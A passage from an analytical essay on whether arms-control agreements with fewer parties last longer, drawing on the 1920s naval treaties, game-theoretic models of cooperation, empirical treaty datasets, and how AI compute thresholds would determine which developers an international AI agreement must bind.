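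A larger group is also more likely to include a government that cares little about the future, cannot tell cheating from compliance, or is too weak at home to follow a consistent policy. Japan's cabinet had this last problem after it lost control over the size of the fleet in 1933, and one such government among the five parties was enough to end the Washington treaty.

Oye uses the prisoner's dilemma to explain why punishment is harder with more parties. Each of two suspects gains by confessing, whatever the other does, but both do better if neither confesses than if both do. If they expect to face the same choice many times, each can deter the other by threatening to confess next time if the other confesses now. Among twenty suspects, one confession may convict them all, so a suspect who retaliates also harms the eighteen who kept silent, and they may then retaliate too.

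Building more warships as a punishment has the same drawback, which is why Britain did not use the 1930 escalator clause against France. Punishing also costs the punisher money, so each party would rather leave it to another, and a larger group has more parties to leave it to.

Governments can reduce these problems by agreeing in advance on joint penalties and on what counts as a violation. Oye's example is the list of goods that Japan and the NATO countries agreed not to sell to the Soviet Union. Governments can also negotiate in smaller groups, which makes agreement more likely but usually reduces what it achieves. Smaller groups do not work for an embargo, because a single supplier outside the group can sell the buyer what it needs.

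### How patient the parties have to be

The theory of repeated games gives these arguments only mixed support. In a simple model, n governments decide each year whether to restrain themselves. Restraint costs a government c and gives every government, including itself, a benefit b. No government would restrain itself alone, because b is smaller than c, but each government gains if all of them do, because nb is larger than c. Everyone keeps the agreement until somebody cheats, and then all restraint ends for good.

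A government that keeps the agreement gets nb − c each year. One that cheats saves the cost c but loses the benefit of its own restraint, so it gets (n − 1)b that year and nothing afterwards. The choice depends on the discount factor, δ, which is the value a government places today on a gain of 1 next year. A patient government has a δ close to 1. Keeping the agreement is at least as good as cheating if

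(nb − c)/(1 − δ) ≥ (n − 1)b,

which rearranges to

δ ≥ (c − b)/((n − 1)b).

The effect of adding parties depends on what happens to b. In the table, c is always 1, and b is 0.75 in the first three rows. In the last two rows, restraint by all the parties is worth a total of 1.5 to each, however many there are, so b = 1.5/n, which is also 0.75 when there are two parties.

| Benefit of one party's restraint to each party | Parties | Gain from cheating for one year | Yearly value of the agreement to each party | Discount factor needed |
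|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 2 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 0.75 | 5 | 0.25 | 2.75 | 0.08 |
| 0.75 | 20 | 0.25 | 14.00 | 0.02 |
| 0.30 | 5 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| 0.075 | 20 | 0.925 | 0.50 | 0.65 |

When b stays at 0.75, each additional party makes the agreement more valuable to the others, while the gain from cheating remains 0.25. A cheat therefore has more to lose in a larger group, and even an impatient government will keep to the agreement. When the total benefit is fixed, the agreement is worth 0.50 a year to each party, whatever the size of the group. But as the group grows, each party's restraint contributes less, so a party gives up less by cheating, and the gain from cheating rises from 0.25 to 0.925.

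Real cases fall between the two. Each country with a large submarine fleet added to the danger to British shipping, so a promise from France was valuable whatever Japan had promised, while one from Finland, whose fleet was small, would have added almost nothing.

A government with a discount factor of 0.9 would pass every test in the table if the others discovered cheating within a year. If discovery took five years, the number to compare with the last column would be 0.9 to the fifth power, or 0.59. That is just high enough for five parties with a total benefit of 1.5, but too low for twenty parties with the same benefit.

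### False alarms

The reasoning so far has left out mistakes about who is cheating. Suppose each party has a 5 percent chance every year of appearing to cheat when it has not, and that these errors are independent. The chance of a year without a false alarm is then 0.95 for one party and 0.95ⁿ for n parties.

| Parties | Chance of a year without a false alarm | Average time to the first false alarm | Discount factor of 0.9, adjusted for false alarms | Discount factor needed if the total benefit is 1.5 |
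|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.90 | 10.3 years | 0.81 | 0.33 |
| 5 | 0.77 | 4.4 years | 0.70 | 0.58 |
| 20 | 0.36 | 1.6 years | 0.32 | 0.65 |

If any alarm ends the agreement, a party that behaves well may lose the future benefits anyway, so it has less reason to behave well. The adjusted figure, 0.9 times the chance of a quiet year, measures this weaker incentive. Twenty parties with a total benefit of 1.5 cannot keep this agreement however patient they are, because even perfect patience would raise the adjusted figure only to 0.36, and they need at least 0.65. If b stayed at 0.75, twenty parties would still be willing to keep the agreement, but it would probably collapse by accident within two years.

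Governments can avoid this by investigating an alarm or waiting for a second one, but they then take longer to respond to real violations. In 1936, for example, Japan falsely denied the rumours about its giant battleships, and the treaty powers did not raise their own size limit until 1938.

Large groups in general face this difficulty. According to the folk theorem, sufficiently patient players can sustain cooperation in a repeated game, and versions of the theorem hold even when players observe one another imperfectly. But *Repeated Games with Many Players* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2026) proves that when errors affect members independently, cooperation is impossible if monitoring yields too little information per member relative to how heavily they discount the future. *An Anti-Folk Theorem for Large Repeated Games with Imperfect Monitoring* (2014) reaches a similar conclusion for large games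 in which one player's conduct barely changes the signals that the others see. The naval powers had better information than in these cases, because they could count and name individual battleships.

Sugaya and Wolitzky point out that a large population very probably contains some members who will cheat whatever the others do. The rest will cooperate only if they can make the cheats worse off than themselves. This favours penalties aimed at one country, such as refusing to sell it advanced chips, over a general return to racing.

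### Punishments the parties would rather not carry out

The parties might not go through with a punishment as severe as ending all restraint for good. After one of them cheated, they would all do better to meet again and restore the agreement, and a government that expected this would have less reason to fear being caught. Barrett (1997), in *A Theory of International Cooperation*, therefore counts only punishments that the other parties would still want to carry out after someone had cheated.

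The best punishment of this kind, Barrett shows, is one that fits the offence. A government that cheated for a year must restrain itself for a year while the others do not, and then everyone resumes. During that year each of the others gets b, from the restraint of the cheat. If they forgave the offence and carried on as before, each would get nb − c. They will punish only if b is at least as large as nb − c, which means that

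n ≤ 1 + c/b.

With c at 1 and b at 0.75, an agreement can have at most two parties. If one of two parties cheats, the other gets 0.75 by punishing it and 0.50 by forgiving it, so the threat to punish is believable. If one of five cheats, each of the other four gets 0.75 by punishing it and 2.75 by forgiving it, so they would forgive, and every party would know this in advance. The large gains that a cheater stood to lose in the earlier calculation now make the other parties too eager to restore the agreement.

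With a total benefit of 1.5, b is 0.3 for five parties, and the limit rises to four. For twenty parties, b is 0.075, and the limit rises to fourteen. In neither case can all the parties be held to the agreement. In one of Barrett's examples, up to 150 countries can cooperate fully, but each gives up 149 to receive benefits of 150. Barrett concludes that all the world's governments can sustain full cooperation only when they have little to gain from it.

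The Montreal Protocol, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, is an apparent counterexample because almost every country is a party to it. Barrett argues that a ban was worth so much to each industrial country that it would have acted alone. The treaty's harder task was to bring in poorer countries and keep production from moving to countries outside it, so it restricts trade with non-signatories.

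Barrett's test may be too strict. Stone, Slantchev and London (2008), in *Choosing How to Cooperate*, doubt that it is realistic, because governments cannot always adjust an institution to survive new circumstances. The test may also suit agreements on the ozone layer better than agreements on weapons. Countries can usually continue their own ban on harmful chemicals safely while another country goes on producing them, but if one country builds battleships, its rivals may be in danger unless they build too, so they need no special resolve to respond. American officials in 1934, for example, were quite prepared to race Japan.

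### The smallest sufficient group

Barrett also considers governments that always keep a treaty they join, so their only decision is whether to join. If k governments join, they gain from restraint when kb is greater than c, even if everyone outside carries on as before. Theorists call the smallest group that meets this condition the k-group. With c at 1, it has two members when b is 0.75, four when b is 0.3 and fourteen when b is 0.075. These are the same numbers as the limits on punishment. Assuming perfect compliance therefore allows no more cooperation in this game, because the temptation to stay out is what limits it.

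In Barrett's model, exactly this many governments join. If one of them left, the rest would no longer gain from restraint and would stop too, so the government that left would lose everything it gained from the treaty. Once the group is large enough, its members will continue whether or not another government joins, so that government would give up 1 by joining and gain only b.

Outsiders do better than members. If four of five governments join and b is 0.3, each member gets 0.2 a year and the outsider gets 1.2. If all five joined, each would get 0.5. Every government would like to be the one left out, so they may spend a long time waiting for one another to join.

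This is fairly encouraging for arms control, because a treaty can be worth having even if some parties stay out. But a treaty with just enough parties to work is fragile, since it ends if one leaves.

### Large and small parties

Real governments differ in size, and this can make the sufficient group smaller. If each of the five Washington navies contributes to the total benefit of 1.5 in proportion to its ceiling on capital ships, American or British restraint is worth 0.46 to every party, Japanese restraint 0.28, and French or Italian restraint 0.15. Each party still loses 1 by restraining itself.

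Britain and the United States together provide benefits of 0.92, slightly less than what a party gives up by limiting its navy. Adding Japan raises the benefits to about 1.2, so three parties are enough, whereas four would be needed if all were equal. If any of the three left, the other two would lose by continuing. The numbers are invented, and in reality the larger navies had more to give up. Still, the three powers did limit their smaller ships in 1930 without France and Italy, and Britain and the United States did not keep to their totals once Japan had left.

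Stone and colleagues examine unequal size in more detail, using a model in which a leading state chooses which others to include and how much effort to demand from each. Every member makes the same effort and bears the same burden, but a large state's effort produces more. A small state contributes so little that its benefits would hardly change if it stopped, so small states are the first to drop out as the demands rise. The leader must therefore accept fewer members if it wants each to promise more.

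A stronger leader chooses a smaller group and demands more of it. In the simulations, the leader grew from about a third to half of the other states' combined size. When there were few other states and many of them were large, the leader's demands rose by 47 percent and the members' share of the others' combined size fell from 62 to 54 percent. When most of the other states were small, the demands rose by 59 percent and the share fell from 44 to 32 percent.

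These results depend on the rule of equal effort. Stone and colleagues acknowledge that separate quotas for each country could bring everyone in, but think them unrealistic because governments would haggle over them. The naval record partly contradicts this, since the 5:5:3 ratio was a set of separate quotas and Britain got Soviet agreement in 1937 by granting an exemption for one ocean. The failed talks at Rome in 1924 fit their view better, because Spain, Greece and the Soviet Union each had a different reason for claiming more.

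### Races between AI developers

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models developers who compete without any agreement. In the model, n teams try to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus s. The team with the highest score wins, and its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

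A success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If another team succeeds, the losers get 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. At e = 1, losing is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose first that no team knows anybody's capability, including its own. If a team reduces its safety by a small amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it. But it would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case the reduction only makes a disaster more likely. The gain and the loss balance when

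s = μ/(en),

as long as μ is less than en. If μ is larger, the teams choose complete safety.

Adding teams lowers s because each team becomes less likely to win. It therefore has less reason to worry about what would happen if it won with an unsafe system. The paper's formulas give the following risks of disaster:

| What teams know about capabilities | Enmity (e) | Maximum capability (μ) | Two teams | Five teams |
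|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 1 | 50% | 80% |
| Everyone's | 1 | 1 | 67% | 83% |
| Only their own | 0.5 | 1 | 56% | 72% |
| Only their own | 0.5 | 5 | 3.0% | 1.3% |

The last row is an exception. When capability matters much more than risk-taking and each team knows only its own capability, only weak teams cut corners. With five teams, the best is less likely to be weak.

Several of the model's assumptions make the race more dangerous. Only one team can win, and extra safety always slows a team down. The teams choose once, so none can slow down on condition that the others do. A new team also brings its own capability and takes no staff or computers from the existing ones. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out another assumption, that a disaster hits all firms equally. Under these assumptions, a race among more teams is usually more dangerous. This does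 not show that an agreement among them is harder to reach, and the greater danger would give them more to gain from one.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) presents a more recent model, in which labs choose how much computing power to devote to making their systems more capable. A lab that advances faster has a better chance of commercial leadership, but a catastrophe at any lab destroys the prospects of all. With two labs, each devotes 11 percent of its computing power to this research, and the probability of catastrophe is 53 percent. With three, each devotes 50 percent, and the probability is 75 percent. With four or five, each devotes 95 percent, the most the model allows, and the probability is 81 percent.

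These probabilities are illustrative. Gan took the 75 percent for three labs from an existing scenario and fitted the model to it, so only the comparison between different numbers of labs is a finding. The three labs could reduce the probability to 6 percent by following a common rule on research.

As in the repeated game, the effect of an additional participant depends largely on what it changes. Gan's main calculation holds the industry's total hazard fixed at any given level of research, so each of five labs accounts for a fifth of the hazard and has less reason to slow down than each of two labs would. If each lab instead adds a fixed hazard of its own, labs may slow down as others join. The total risk still rises in every case Gan calculates as the number of labs grows from one to five, because more labs could cause an accident.

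Gan also finds that the incentive to race would disappear if all labs published their findings about capability immediately, because no lab could then get ahead. In practice, labs publish late or keep some work private, and foreign rivals can use what the labs publish.

Developers may also be able to slow down without a formal rule if they can respond to one another over time. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) analyses two firms that choose their speed continuously and would both lose their future profits in a disaster. When the firms are equally advanced, they can both pause as long as their systems are not too far beyond what safety research can handle, but past that point they race. Because the analysis covers only two firms, it does not show how much a third would narrow the range in which they can pause.

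## Have arms agreements with fewer parties done better?

Most of the theory suggests that small groups usually find restraint easier, so arms agreements with fewer parties should have a better record. Political scientists have compiled several datasets of arms agreements, but most of their studies did not test whether the number of parties mattered. One study compared how well governments complied with two-party and larger agreements and found no significant difference.

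### European agreements since 1919

Lippert (2024), in *Conventional Arms Control Agreements in Europe*, compared 22 agreements between rival states, from the peace treaties of 1919 to the Minsk agreements on Ukraine. The set includes the Washington and London naval treaties. Lippert gave each agreement a score for success that depends mainly on how long it worked:

- 0 for up to ten years;
- 0.4 for ten to twenty years;
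- 0.6 for more than twenty years, if the main rivals later suspended it or left;
- 1 if it is still in effect, led to a similar agreement, or became unnecessary because the rivalry ended.

The Washington treaty was in force for thirteen years and scored 0.4. The London treaties scored 0. Thirteen of the 22 agreements scored 1. Lippert treats the bands as guidelines and also considers whether the parties later went to war. The scale does not measure how many weapons an agreement removed, so the battleships scrapped after 1922 did not raise the Washington treaty's score.

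Lippert then looked for combinations of four conditions that went with high or low scores: whether the parties gave an outside body a substantial role in carrying out the agreement, whether they capped national forces, whether they demilitarised a particular place, and whether great-power rivals took part. The number of parties was not one of the conditions.

| Combination | Agreements | Scores |
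|---|---|---|
| Outside body; no great-power rivals; no national caps | Cyprus, Transdniestria (in Moldova), Belfast, Western European Union | 1 each |
| Outside body; no great-power rivals; no demilitarised area | Western European Union, Balkans | 1 each |
| Great-power rivals; demilitarised area; no national caps; no outside body | Spitsbergen, the Åland Islands, and two on the Turkish Straits | 1 each |
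| Great-power rivals; national caps; no demilitarised area; no outside body | London naval treaties, Anglo-German naval agreement, INF (missiles), CFE (tanks, aircraft and other conventional weapons) | 0, 0, 0.6, 0.4 |
| Demilitarised area; no great-power rivals; no national caps; no outside body | Two between Finland and Soviet Russia | 0.4, 0 |

The Washington treaty fits none of these combinations, because it capped national fleets and also froze bases in the Pacific, which Lippert counts as demilitarisation. The only other agreement with the same four codes, the 1990 settlement on Germany, scored 1.

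The fourth row is the most relevant to whether the number of parties matters. The Anglo-German agreement and the INF treaty each began with two parties, the London treaties had between three and five, and the CFE treaty had 22 when it was signed. All limited the forces of great-power rivals, and none fully succeeded, whatever the number of parties.

Six of the 22 agreements were essentially between two governments, and their average score is 0.50, compared with 0.76 for the rest. This difference does not mean that extra parties help. The Spitsbergen, Åland and second Straits agreements each had at least nine signatories, but each covered a single group of islands or a single waterway, where most of the signatories had no forces to give up.

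With so few cases, these results are fragile. Lippert's article codes the 1936 convention on the Turkish Straits as demilitarising an area, while the appendix codes it as having no geographic limits. Agreements on Kosovo, Georgia and Ukraine have the same four codes, but only the one on Ukraine failed.

Lippert found a strong relationship between an agreement's success and the presence of third-party states or international organisations. A simple count of participants includes both states that join to monitor or guarantee an agreement and rivals whose forces need limiting, even though their roles are quite different.

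### Oversight, longevity and compliance

*What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* (Wan, Tefera and colleagues, 2026) sorts 128 agreements from 1817 to 2021 by form of oversight. In the strictest group, an independent body can confirm what states report. In the next, states report on themselves and nobody checks the reports. In a third, states can only raise concerns with one another. Nearly 40 percent of the agreements had no oversight.

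Wan and colleagues did not compare small agreements with large ones. According to the Alva Myrdal Centre's *Data on Nuclear Rivalries, Negotiations, and Agreements*, the database they used was designed for comparing agreements, so it might support such a test. They found that governments made 17 agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s. The 1990s agreements included both the Chemical Weapons Convention, which is open to every state, and agreements between Washington and Moscow. Wan and colleagues think verification depends on rivals trusting each other when both feel vulnerable, which would explain the timing better than the number of parties does.

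Kreps, in *The Institutional Design of Arms Control Agreements*, lists agreements proposed since 1945, including some that never took effect. Budlong (2021) used the list to study how long agreements last in a master's thesis, *The Institutional Design of Arms Control*. Of the 48 agreements, 29 had entered into force. Budlong tested whether long agreements, defined as those lasting more than 24 years, were more likely to have a nuclear-armed party, as 23 agreements did, but did not test the number of parties. Long agreements usually included a nuclear-armed state, but most of the agreements that didn't fit this pattern were too recent to have lasted 24 years.

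Budlong also found that agreements without verification tended to last longer. Seventeen of the 29 had none, and most of the other 12 were between the United States and the Soviet Union or Russia. The result might therefore reflect the rivalry between those countries, or having only two parties, as much as any effect of verification.

Budlong suggests that more states might create more disputes, but that a two-party agreement might be fragile because either party can end it. Budlong leaves both ideas for later research, but the thesis cites Andrew Reddie's dissertation, *Governing Insecurity*, which examined how the design of agreements affects compliance and found no significant difference between bilateral and multilateral agreements. This is the most direct evidence available, though arms agreements are so few that a real difference could easily go undetected.

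*21st Century Trust Issues*, an undergraduate thesis (Moheb, 2021), examined whether agreements with more parties use more methods of verification. Across 45 agreements, every hundred additional parties were associated with about 0.4 fewer methods, out of a possible five, a difference that could be due to chance. Among regional agreements alone, and among those open to all countries, agreements with more parties tended to use more methods. The overall decline therefore seems to come from comparing two-party agreements with much larger ones. The number of methods is also weak evidence of whether they worked.

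### Ten agreements compared

The agreements below are well-known examples, not a representative sample. The table gives the number of parties at the start for agreements that have ended, and the approximate current number for the three largest.

| Agreement | Parties | Weapons | Verification | In force | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rush–Bagot, 1817 | 2 | Warships on the Great Lakes and Lake Champlain | None | Since 1817 | Still in force, with changes by consent |
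| Washington, 1922 | 5 | Capital ships and aircraft carriers | None; governments reported their own ships | 1923–36 | Halted the battleship race; ended after Japan gave notice |
| Anglo-German, 1935 | 2 | Warships of all types | No inspections | 1935–39 | Germany renounced it |
| SALT I Interim Agreement, 1972 | 2 | Launchers for long-range nuclear missiles | Each side's own satellites and other intelligence | 1972–77 | Froze launchers, but not the number of warheads on each missile |
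| INF, 1987 | 2 | Ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | Inspections and satellites | 1988–2019 | Both sides destroyed their missiles; Russia later broke the treaty and the United States left |
| CFE, 1990 | 22 | Tanks, artillery, combat aircraft and other conventional weapons | Inspections | 1992–2023 | Large cuts; Russia stopped taking part in 2007 |
| New START, 2010 | 2 | Long-range nuclear weapons | Inspections and satellites | 2011–26 | Russia suspended its participation in 2023; no successor |
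| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | About 190 | Biological weapons | None | Since 1975 | Still in force; the Soviet Union ran a large secret programme |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, 1993 | 193 | Chemical weapons | Inspections by an international body | Since 1997 | Members destroyed all declared stocks; Syria used chemical weapons after joining |
| Mine Ban Convention, 1997 | About 160 | Anti-personnel mines | Reports by governments | Since 1999 | Members destroyed most of their stocks; five countries near Russia have left |

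The five two-party agreements lasted about four, five, fifteen, thirty-one and more than two hundred years. The median, fifteen years, is close to the thirteen years of the Washington treaty and to the roughly fifteen years Russia took part in the CFE treaty. The three largest agreements are still in force, so by duration alone they have the best record.

But duration partly reflects what the parties agreed at the start. SALT I was meant to last five years. New START had a ten-year term and allowed one five-year extension, which took effect in February 2021 (Congressional Research Service, *Arms Control and Nonproliferation*, 2023). The treaty therefore lasted as long as its terms allowed, although Russia had stopped cooperating with verification three years before the end. The three largest agreements have no end date and can remain in force while some members break them. The same report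 notes American concerns that Russia was violating both the biological and chemical weapons conventions.

The table also shows no link between the number of parties and verification. The Chemical Weapons Convention has 193 parties and an inspectorate, while the Biological Weapons Convention has nearly as many parties but no inspectorate. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* counts over a dozen nuclear agreements with verification requirements since the Second World War, but only two major non-nuclear ones, the CFE treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention.

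### Why a simple comparison misleads

Governments choose the parties to an agreement to suit the weapon. According to Budlong, the United States had about 26,000 nuclear warheads in 1970 and the Soviet Union nearly 12,000. The two could therefore limit the largest arsenals by themselves. Many more countries could produce biological weapons, so a ban needed many members. Comparing SALT I with the Biological Weapons Convention thus means comparing two kinds of weapon as well as two sizes of group. The difficulty also differs, because the two-party agreements in the table mostly limited weapons that rival powers relied on for their defence.

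An agreement's design also reflects how much governments trust one another. Kreps's 2018 article, which has the same title as the dataset, describes a dilemma in nuclear agreements. Governments that fear cheating want stricter legal terms, but those terms also restrict their own freedom. If governments choose strict terms and inspections when they expect cheating, the strictest agreements may fail more often even if the terms help.

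Failed talks are another problem, because they usually leave no treaty to count. Suppose that governments make twenty attempts at a two-party agreement and twenty at an agreement among twenty parties, with these invented results:

| | Attempts | Agreements reached | Agreements that last | Share of agreements that last | Share of attempts that produce a lasting agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
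| Two parties | 20 | 10 | 5 | 50% | 25% |
| Twenty parties | 20 | 4 | 3 | 75% | 15% |

A researcher with only a list of treaties would conclude that larger groups do better, even though the larger groups produced fewer lasting agreements from the same number of attempts. Kreps's list reduces this bias by including 19 agreements that never took effect, but Budlong had to leave them out because they had no lifespan to measure. The list also begins too late to include the failures at Rome in 1924 and Geneva in 1927.

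The arms trade convention signed in Geneva in 1925 shows how a large group can fail even after agreeing on a text. According to SIPRI's *Annex A. Arms control and disarmament agreements* (2023), the convention needed 14 ratifications, and 16 governments eventually deposited them. But it never took effect, because many had made their ratification conditional on ratification by others. Another 22 countries signed but never ratified. Conditional ratification can also block a two-party treaty, but under this convention a government might have had to wait for several others.

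The official number of parties can also greatly exceed the number of governments that give something up. Only eight of the Chemical Weapons Convention's 193 members declared stockpiles of chemical weapons, so the number that had to destroy weapons is much closer to the size of the Washington treaty. Similarly, most members of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty had no nuclear weapons. Promises from members without stockpiles still have some value, since many of them could make chemical weapons if they wished. But a government gives up little by promising not to acquire a weapon it does not want, so a long list of such promises is poor evidence that large groups can agree to painful cuts.

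The CFE treaty's 22 original parties belonged to two alliances, NATO and the Warsaw Pact. The treaty gave each alliance the same ceilings, and the members of each then divided its share among themselves, so in some respects the 22 governments negotiated as two parties. The Warsaw Pact dissolved soon after the signing, and several of its former members later joined NATO. Lippert thinks such changes make national limits hard to maintain. Russia withdrew from the treaty partly because it objected to NATO's expansion.

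How the agreements rank also depends on how success is defined. The Washington treaty looks mediocre judged by how long it lasted, but it led three navies to scrap many ships, and governments largely kept to its limits on capital ships. The Biological Weapons Convention has lasted more than fifty years, but the Soviet Union violated it on a huge scale. The cluster munitions convention attracted many members, but not the countries that matter most.

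### What the record supports

The firmest conclusion is that having few parties is neither necessary nor sufficient for an arms agreement to last. The Chemical Weapons Convention has lasted with almost every country as a member, while the Anglo-German naval agreement had two parties and collapsed within four years. An article in War on the Rocks likewise rejects the belief that only bilateral or only multilateral arms control can work.

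There is better support for the narrower claim that rival powers have nearly always capped their total numbers of important weapons in small groups. The Washington and London naval treaties, SALT I and New START all had between two and five parties, and the CFE treaty was between two alliances. This pattern is consistent with separate quotas being hard to negotiate among many governments. But the evidence cannot settle the point, because the groups may have been small only because few countries had large fleets or nuclear arsenals.

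### Where the number of parties ranks

In *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, Scharre and Lamberth (2022) judged historical cases one by one instead of coding and counting them. CNAS (2022), the American think tank that published the study, notes that it covers failures as well as successes, which partly avoids the bias towards signed treaties.

In their later article, Lamberth and Scharre first ask whether governments want to control a weapon. That depends on its military value compared with how cruel, indiscriminate or destabilising they consider it. They then ask whether control is feasible, which depends on four conditions:

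- the rule is clear, and preferably simple;
- governments are able to comply, without much risk of breaking the rule by accident;
- each can verify that the others comply;
- few countries are needed for the agreement to work.

The number of countries is therefore one of four conditions for feasibility, and feasibility matters only if governments want an agreement. Lamberth and Scharre do not weight the conditions, but their main example suggests that military value matters more than the number of countries. Nuclear weapons are more horrible than chemical weapons, and only nine countries have them. But those nine have not agreed to give them up, while 193 countries have renounced chemical weapons. Lamberth and Scharre attribute the difference to the unique political and military value of nuclear weapons, and conclude that arms control works best for weapons that are not especially valuable.

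Restraint between only two countries can also break down if the rule is clear but too easy to break by accident. Early in the Second World War, Britain and Germany both avoided bombing each other's cities. In August 1940, German bombers flew off course and hit central London by mistake. Britain bombed Berlin in reply, and Hitler then began the Blitz.

Having few parties can sometimes make up for an agreement's other weaknesses. Complete bans generally hold up better in wartime than rules with exceptions, because everyone can recognise a violation. The American and Soviet missile treaties were much more complicated, with detailed rules on what each side could build. Lamberth and Scharre think the complexity was manageable partly because only two governments had to agree, and partly because the treaties governed what they built in peacetime rather than what they used in war. The Washington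 treaty had similar advantages.

Lamberth and Scharre give three main reasons why military AI will be hard to control. It is a general-purpose technology, it is still developing, and nobody can easily see from outside what a piece of software does. They treat the large number of actors as a consequence of AI being general-purpose. Even an agreement between two governments would need a way to check software that either could alter after the inspectors left.

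## Who would have to be bound by an AI agreement?

Lamberth and Scharre have the whole range of military uses in mind when they warn that numerous actors would have to agree to any rule on AI. An agreement could be much narrower. Governments would have to control perhaps a dozen companies, nearly all of them American or Chinese, to stop only the very largest training runs, but everybody with a good computer to stop people misusing models that anyone can already download.

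### Countries with leading developers

The three leading AI companies in late 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, are all American. In November, Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the two highest scores on a general capability index, according to *Our latest work* by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks models, chips and data centres. Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) also develop models in the United States. The best-known Chinese developers are Moonshot AI (maker of the Kimi models), Z.ai (GLM), DeepSeek and Alibaba (Qwen). The main European developer is Mistral, in France.

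A looser definition includes more countries. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* counts 50 notable models released in the United States in 2025, 30 in China and 5 in South Korea. But a model can be notable without being near the frontier, because the criteria in Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* include academic citations and large numbers of users.

The field is smaller when measured by computing power. Poleg finds in *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated* that the United States and China account for nearly all the estimated training compute in Epoch's database of notable models. In June 2025, Epoch AI put the American share of the AI supercomputer capacity in its records at about 75 percent and the Chinese share at 15 percent. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has about 7 percent of the capacity of the largest American one. China still matters despite its smaller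 share, because its developers have stayed within months of the leaders while using much less compute.

An agreement with many signatories may still cover few of these developers. In September 2026, leaders and ministers from 21 countries, together with the European Commission, called for mandatory testing of frontier models before release and suggested a new international body to set standards and verify compliance. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, reports that the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India did not sign. Four times as many governments supported the statement as signed the Washington treaty, but they did not include any of the three countries where the developers named above are based.

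The Commission's signature may matter more than most of the others, because the Commission already has legal powers over companies that offer AI models in Europe. The European Union makes AI law for 27 countries, so an agreement might treat it as one party, much as the Washington treaty treated the British Empire.

### What the compute thresholds cover

California's law applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations and mainly requires disclosure. Developers with annual revenue of more than $500 million have extra duties, including publishing a general safety framework for their frontier models, according to WilmerHale's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB-53)* (2025). The law focuses on catastrophes, which it defines as single incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage, according to the National Law Review.

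The EU's AI Act uses a lower threshold, 10^25, to identify models that pose "systemic risks", which their developers must assess and reduce. The Commission can also place a model in this category on other grounds and must publish a list of all such models, as Mishcon de Reya's *Article 52* shows.

Neither law limits how much compute a developer may use. The draft treaty of November 2025, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, a hundredth of California's threshold. Anyone planning a run between 10^22 and 10^24 operations would need approval and have to accept monitoring.

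Lowering a threshold can change the number of developers it covers dramatically. Epoch AI estimated the training compute of large models that developers had disclosed by mid-2025. Sorting its estimates by developer and country gives the following counts:

| Country | Developers above 10^26 | Developers at or above 10^25 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | xAI, Anthropic | xAI, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia, Inflection |
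| China | None | ByteDance, Z.ai, Huawei |
| France | None | Mistral |
| Saudi Arabia | None | Aramco |
| Total | 2 | 12 |

Cutting the threshold tenfold raised the number of models from 2 to 33, the number of developers from 2 to 12, and the number of countries from 1 to 4.

The estimates are rough. Epoch thought Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 had probably used between 5 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26 operations, so it might belong below the higher threshold of 10^26. Several OpenAI and Google models had no numerical estimate and might belong above it. The number of developers above 10^26 could therefore have been anywhere from one to four, all of them American. At the lower threshold of 10^25, the estimate for Aramco's model was 1.1 × 10^25, so Saudi Arabia would drop off the list if that figure were slightly too high. Epoch also found 22 other models that might have exceeded 10^25. The negotiators at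 Washington did not have this problem with battleships, because a government was very unlikely to misclassify one by accident.

Even the lower threshold left out DeepSeek, whose R1 model took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train. The draft agreement describes R1 as near the frontier, and the agreement's limit of 10^24 operations would have prohibited that training run. A high threshold can therefore shorten the list of developers by leaving out some that matter.

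The count also grows as more developers reach a fixed threshold. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 by the start of 2027, with a plausible range of 10 to 80, and more than 200 by 2030. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* made a separate forecast:

| | April 2025 | End of 2028 (median forecast) |
|---|---|---|
| Models above 10^26 | 2 | 81 |
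| Models above 10^25 | About 30 | 165 |

According to *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025), the lower threshold covered about fifteen times as many models as the higher one in 2025, but would cover only twice as many by the end of 2028. A tenfold cut in the threshold has the most effect when the higher threshold is close to the frontier, which few developers have reached.

Lawmakers could keep the list short by raising the threshold as training runs grow. In Epoch AI's median scenario, only eleven notable models a year would use more than a tenth of the compute of the largest run in 2030. California has made some provision for raising the threshold. From January 2027, a state agency must recommend each year whether to update the definitions in its AI safety law, according to Inside Global Tech's *California Governor Signs Landmark AI Safety Legislation* (2025). But a model doesn't become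 safer when others overtake it, so each time lawmakers raise the threshold, they exempt developers whose models seemed dangerous enough to regulate a few years before.

### How many could cross a lower limit

These counts include only developers that have already crossed a threshold. That is enough for a disclosure law, but a ban also has to bind everyone who could cross the threshold later. The 1922 limit of 35,000 tons per battleship had to cover countries that could build a larger one, whether or not they had one.

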